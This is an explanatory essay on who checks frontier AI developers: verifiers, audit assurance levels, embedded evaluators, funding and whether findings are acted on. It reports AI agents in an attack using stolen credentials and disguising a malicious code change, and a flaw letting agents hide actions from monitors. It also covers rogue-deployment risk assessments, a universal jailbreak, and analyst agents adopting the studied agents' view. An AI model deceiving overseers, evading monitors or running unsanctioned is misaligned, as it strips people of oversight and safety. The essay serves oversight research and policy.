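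Legislators can reduce these problems by setting requirements that stay relevant as models improve, such as a limit on yearly risk or a duty to publish token budgets, retest at fixed intervals, or show how an old threshold translates to a new test. For example, a law could require a developer whose capability curve is still rising to either keep testing or treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold. That rule would still work with future tests.

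### The case for and against private verifiers

Licensing private verifiers would spread the work beyond a single government institute. Verifiers could compete for specialists and try different methods, so they would be less likely to share the same blind spot. The government would have to judge a few verifiers instead of testing every model itself. Fathom also argues that verifiers would be accountable for real-world results, since they could lose their licences if their work proved unreliable.

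But competition could also reward leniency, because a developer chooses its verifier and would rather hire one that is likely to approve its framework. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company, says in an interview for Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that she helps her clients define what "good" means "a hundred percent of the time", because clear standards don't exist. That is reasonable when a carmaker wants to know whether a navigation assistant distracts drivers, but much less so when an AI developer is deciding how much pandemic risk to impose on everyone else.

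Revoking licences after failures is a weak check on rare disasters. Suppose one verifier approves models with a 1 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe, and a stricter one accepts only 0.1 per cent. The lax verifier has a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, compared with 99 per cent for the strict one, so a regulator that waited for disasters usually couldn't tell them apart. Fathom itself wants the bill to give the government more tools for closing gaps early. For example, the government could give every verifier the same model with a planted weakness and see which ones find it.

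Supporters often compare verifiers to financial auditors. Auditors compete for clients, but all check accounts against the same published rules. The Fathom article describes how the United States built those rules, along with licensing and oversight of auditors, over decades, often after scandals such as Enron. AI verification has no equivalent system yet. Shea Brown, who runs an AI auditing firm, says clients can't easily tell which evaluators are competent. It is also unclear who would be liable if an approved system caused harm.

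The accounting comparison therefore supports private verifiers only if someone else sets a common standard. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have to set minimum requirements for assessments. It could ask a government institute to design a core set of tests that every verifier must run, and let verifiers add their own. Developers could still look for a lenient verifier, but not for one that skipped the core tests.

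### When a court has to decide

Without an agreed testing standard, a judge may have to decide what counts as adequate after something has gone wrong. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

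The suit relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) says the complaint cites more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI reported losing control of agents during testing. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 occasions counted as one violation, each defendant would owe only $200,000, so the other demands matter more. California also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

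No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but common practice is an unreliable measure of adequate testing, because a whole industry can test its models badly.

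## Who should check the results, and what makes a checker independent?

A court examines a developer's testing only after something has gone wrong. An outside checker could find the same faults earlier, if the developer lets the checker see enough. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) gives three reasons for using outside checkers: to confirm a developer's claims, to apply independent methods and to add expertise.

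M's company says that M scored 38 per cent on its virology questions, that the new safeguards work and that the remaining risk is low. Outsiders could check these claims in four ways.

| Kind of check | What it could show about M | Access the checker needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the company's tests | Whether M really scores 38 | The questions, the settings and the same version of M | Questions that measure the wrong thing |
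| Design new tests | Whether M can do something the company didn't test | M with and without safeguards, its reasoning traces, time and compute | Problems visible only in company records |
| Review the argument | Whether the results support the claim of low risk | The full safety case, the evidence behind it and answers from staff | Evidence the company left out |
| Audit conduct | Whether the company followed its own framework | Decision records, monitoring logs and private interviews | Weaknesses in the framework itself |

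New tests by an outside body can find problems the developer didn't think to look for. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. The center's experts first thought attackers couldn't use the vulnerabilities, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The resulting attack worked about half the time.

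Outside evaluation of a closed model usually depends on the developer's consent. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023, and developers cooperated on 12 of them. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download.

Reviewing an argument can expose faults that no benchmark would. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and decided that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk.

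### Four levels of assurance

An outside check also depends on the information the checkers receive. If M's company gave them an older version of M, or only the transcripts that looked good, they could do flawless work and still reach the wrong conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an auditor had to take on trust.

- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and can mainly speak about a particular system.
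- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information, so they depend less on the company's statements and can assess risks across the whole company.
- **AAL-3** goes further in the same direction, with auditors taking fewer assumptions for granted. It isn't yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

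The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. At AAL-1, an auditor might confirm M's score and accept the company's word that employees weren't already using a stronger model. At AAL-2, the auditor could ask to see how the company was using its internal models. To reach AAL-4, the auditor would need some way to rule out hidden models and missing logs, and ruling something out about an organisation is at least as hard as ruling something out about a model.

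An audit can also go out of date within days. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and that the conclusion lapse automatically when one of them is no longer true. A finding about M's safeguards would lapse when the company changed them, even if the auditor's next visit was months away.

### Access and security

Each additional person who can read a developer's code or training records could leak them. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that companies worry about embedded evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals. The thefts and probing that METR suffered in 2026 show that outside evaluators can also attract attackers.

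One solution is to let outside checkers see internal information on the company's premises. In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. They could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the premises. They still found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors.

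The restrictions on publishing hurt the public more. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. The exercise probably made OpenAI safer, but it gave everyone else little evidence of how safe. A developer can give evaluators generous access and still strictly limit what they publish.

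*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests compromises. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Software could summarise records that are too sensitive to share, although someone would have to check the summaries. The public could get a redacted report, while the company's board, and sometimes a regulator, received the full version.

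### How METR assessed four companies at once

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the most ambitious outside check so far to cover several developers. It assesses whether AI agents inside the companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents that runs on its own without anyone's knowledge or permission.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning traces. They also supplied confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR added its own tests and public evidence, then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which confidential facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They saw a draft a week before publication,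 and METR made minor changes in response to their comments.

METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand a serious effort to stop it. It expected that to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

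METR had previously needed companies' approval for some of its reports, so writing without a veto was progress. But each company could leave the project without public notice until it approved the use of its confidential information. A fifth company could have joined, disliked its private report and left, and readers wouldn't know. Companies could also remove or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

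METR also acknowledges less formal pressures. It depends on good relations with developers, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. One reader commented that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness helps readers weigh those conclusions, but outsiders can't tell how much each choice softened the report.

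The report was also about two months out of date when it was published in May, because the assessment window closed on 16 March. At their recent pace, time horizons grow by about 40 per cent in two months.

### Six days to investigate an attack

METR had much less time to investigate the Hugging Face attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that a team of three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for preventing another attack.

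The investigation was originally planned to last two days. At first OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and eventually shared 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. METR then picked 100 messages at random, tried to find who had written them, and estimated that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. If METR had stopped after two days, it would have depended on a much smaller sample chosen by the company under investigation.

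Even six days was far too short to read the material, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the roughly 1,300 transcripts averaged only a million tokens each, three people reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than seven years. The team therefore had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, and these agents produced well over a thousand pages.

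These agents made mistakes that METR took some time to notice. One overlooked a large amount of data when it drew a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, the agent being studied had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code and had given the change a harmless-looking description. The agent analysing the case didn't clearly describe this behaviour as malicious and deceptive.

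Using GPT-5.6 Sol as the analyst was a problem because about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident were GPT-5.6 Sol themselves. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis but wasn't confident it would have caught a lie. Having another developer's model check a sample of the same transcripts would have provided a useful comparison, though OpenAI might have hesitated to share the data with it.

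METR's investigators also couldn't run the research model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had locked it away. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough investigation needs this access so that researchers can try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. It also wants to interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of trouble.

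OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general terms of the work. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning in the public report, compared with more than 100 in the private one. METR says it disclosed in the report any other removal that was important to its conclusions. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, METR's post on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for the terms and asked for access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The commenter also suggested that the law should require such investigations after serious incidents. METR's own worry also supports a legal requirement, since it was conscious while editing that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again.

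### Five conditions for evaluators who work inside

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its internal models and records. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised to admit them, with "employee-like access". Six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, set out five conditions for this work.

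1. Evaluators keep full editorial control. No AI developer owns or governs them or does other significant business with them, and their pay never depends on what they find.
2. Each developer admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them report their disagreements.
3. Evaluators can speak freely to the board and publish their findings, evidence and terms. The company can redact only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety.
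4. Companies can't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive a dispute.
5. Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees doing comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

The letter says such terms should become standard and cites the Forum's AEF-1 as an example of how to define them. METR's report on the four companies was an early use of AEF-1.

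OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November. The evaluators' announcements describe the terms, as does thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes OpenAI's announcement.

| Assessor | Scope | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
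| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement |
| Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks from early December, with a longer follow-up intended for 2027 |
| Goodfire, which analyses models' internals | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings |

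This work is substantial. Apollo, for instance, will examine whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers, whether strong tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. Using four organisations also partly meets the Forum's second condition.

The publication terms are mixed. Under Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can appeal to that committee in a dispute. Transluce will also list the access requests OpenAI refused. But OpenAI can ask for redactions of any "non-public information", a much wider category than the Forum allows, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo's terms forbid redacting a finding merely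 because it is unfavourable, and let Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

Contact with staff is more restricted. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI won't confirm something. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that when an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to report a problem privately would therefore have good reason to stay silent.

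Like METR, Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers Transluce's computing, devices and office space and must approve the staff it sends. Goodfire is the hardest of the four to regard as independent. thezvi compares its role to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the approach down.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

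Transluce says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. An outsider can learn from casual messages which problems worry staff before anyone writes a formal report. According to thezvi, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also objected that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. They had been closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation, so they know the subject well, but they have a dispute with their former employer.

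OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and that they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally.

That is a fair defence of a cautious first pilot, since a company can reasonably test its security arrangements before giving full access. But Altman had specified the level of access himself, so the complaint about the promise still stands. The prospect of better access in 2027 also gives the evaluators a reason to avoid offending OpenAI.

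The four assessments involve new tests and reviews of existing ones, but as thezvi notes, none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This is their biggest gap, because if OpenAI skipped a review that its framework requires, there might be no one responsible for noticing.

### Anthropic's programme

The employee-like access that Anthropic gave six METR researchers in October looks closer to the Forum's fifth condition. Anthropic's separate review with METR, which began before the promise, shows that the public can still get little evidence even when reviewers have deep access.

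METR worked on that review from 12 August to 29 October, using interviews with staff and internal data on training, computing and unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but with great uncertainty.

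METR's central estimate is right at the threshold in Anthropic's own framework, a doubling in speed, and its range extends well to both sides. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought it looked as though Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. An outsider with this much access can therefore question a developer's rating of itself, as well as its test scores.

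But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This is a plausible reason to redact the public version, but a weaker reason to leave METR as the only outside reader, because a government institute or a second evaluator could examine the full text in confidence.

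Redactions don't always do this much damage. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's first report on the risk of sabotage by its models and found the redactions justified on balance. METR saw the unredacted report and published an opinion on what Anthropic had removed, which is a useful precedent.

### Who should pay the checker?

In the most familiar model, the developer pays the evaluator, as companies pay their financial auditors. This provides money wherever there is work to do and puts the cost on the company that creates the risk. But an evaluator that earns its income equally from four developers could lose a quarter of it by publishing one harsh report. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes several protections, including disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts and a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. It also recommends that a non-profit body audit the auditors,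 with the power to withdraw their accreditation.

Evaluators funded by philanthropy don't need fees from the developers they check. METR also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. But it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing credits in its six days on the Hugging Face case, so a developer could slow a large investigation by withdrawing its credits. Donors can also lose interest, or prefer to fund work on some risks over others.

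Governments can fund evaluators from taxes, which suits work that protects the public and means the evaluators don't have to rely on clients or donors for money. The UK's AI Security Institute still depends on developers for access. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version before release.

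A pooled fund would combine some of these advantages. Every large developer would pay a fixed levy, and a separate body would choose the evaluators and set their fees. If six developers each paid $20 million a year, the fund would receive $120 million a year, and a critical report wouldn't change what any of them owed. Developers that controlled the body could keep out evaluators they disliked, so it would matter a lot who appointed it.

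METR's experience suggests that changing who pays evaluators would solve only part of the problem. METR takes no fees, but it held back some criticism because it needed companies to give it access again. An evaluator with a legal right of access would have less reason to hold back, whoever paid its staff.

### Do developers act on the findings?

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that outside checks change anything. Casper, Singh and their co-authors collected 1,120 distinct findings from 449 evaluation reports dated March 2023 to August 2026. They classified 211 findings as evidence of a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer, and 179 of those met their criteria for significant risk.

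For 154 of the 179, or 86 per cent, they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and credited to the finding. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211, but only one case led to binding action.

The 86 per cent figure probably overstates how often companies ignore findings, because a company that fixed a flaw quietly, or without saying who had reported it, would count as not responding. Deciding which responses are "proportionate" also takes judgement, and Casper, who contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing* and signed the Forum's letter, has argued for stronger outside checks. Still, even if companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154, they would have left the other 77 significant findings, or 43 per cent of the total, without a proper response.

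When a company fixes faults quietly, outsiders also have to take its word that they're fixed. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had repaired every vulnerability affecting its live monitoring system, but neither group has verified the repairs. The Belfer study contrasts this with practice in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, correcting faults and checking the corrections.

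M's company could adopt a simple version by contract. It would answer each serious finding in writing within 30 days, with either a fix or a reason for not making one, and the evaluator could publish the answer. Before the company could call a problem solved, the same testers would get the final version for at least as long as they had needed to break the earlier one, so a jailbreak found in six hours would require at least six hours for the retest.
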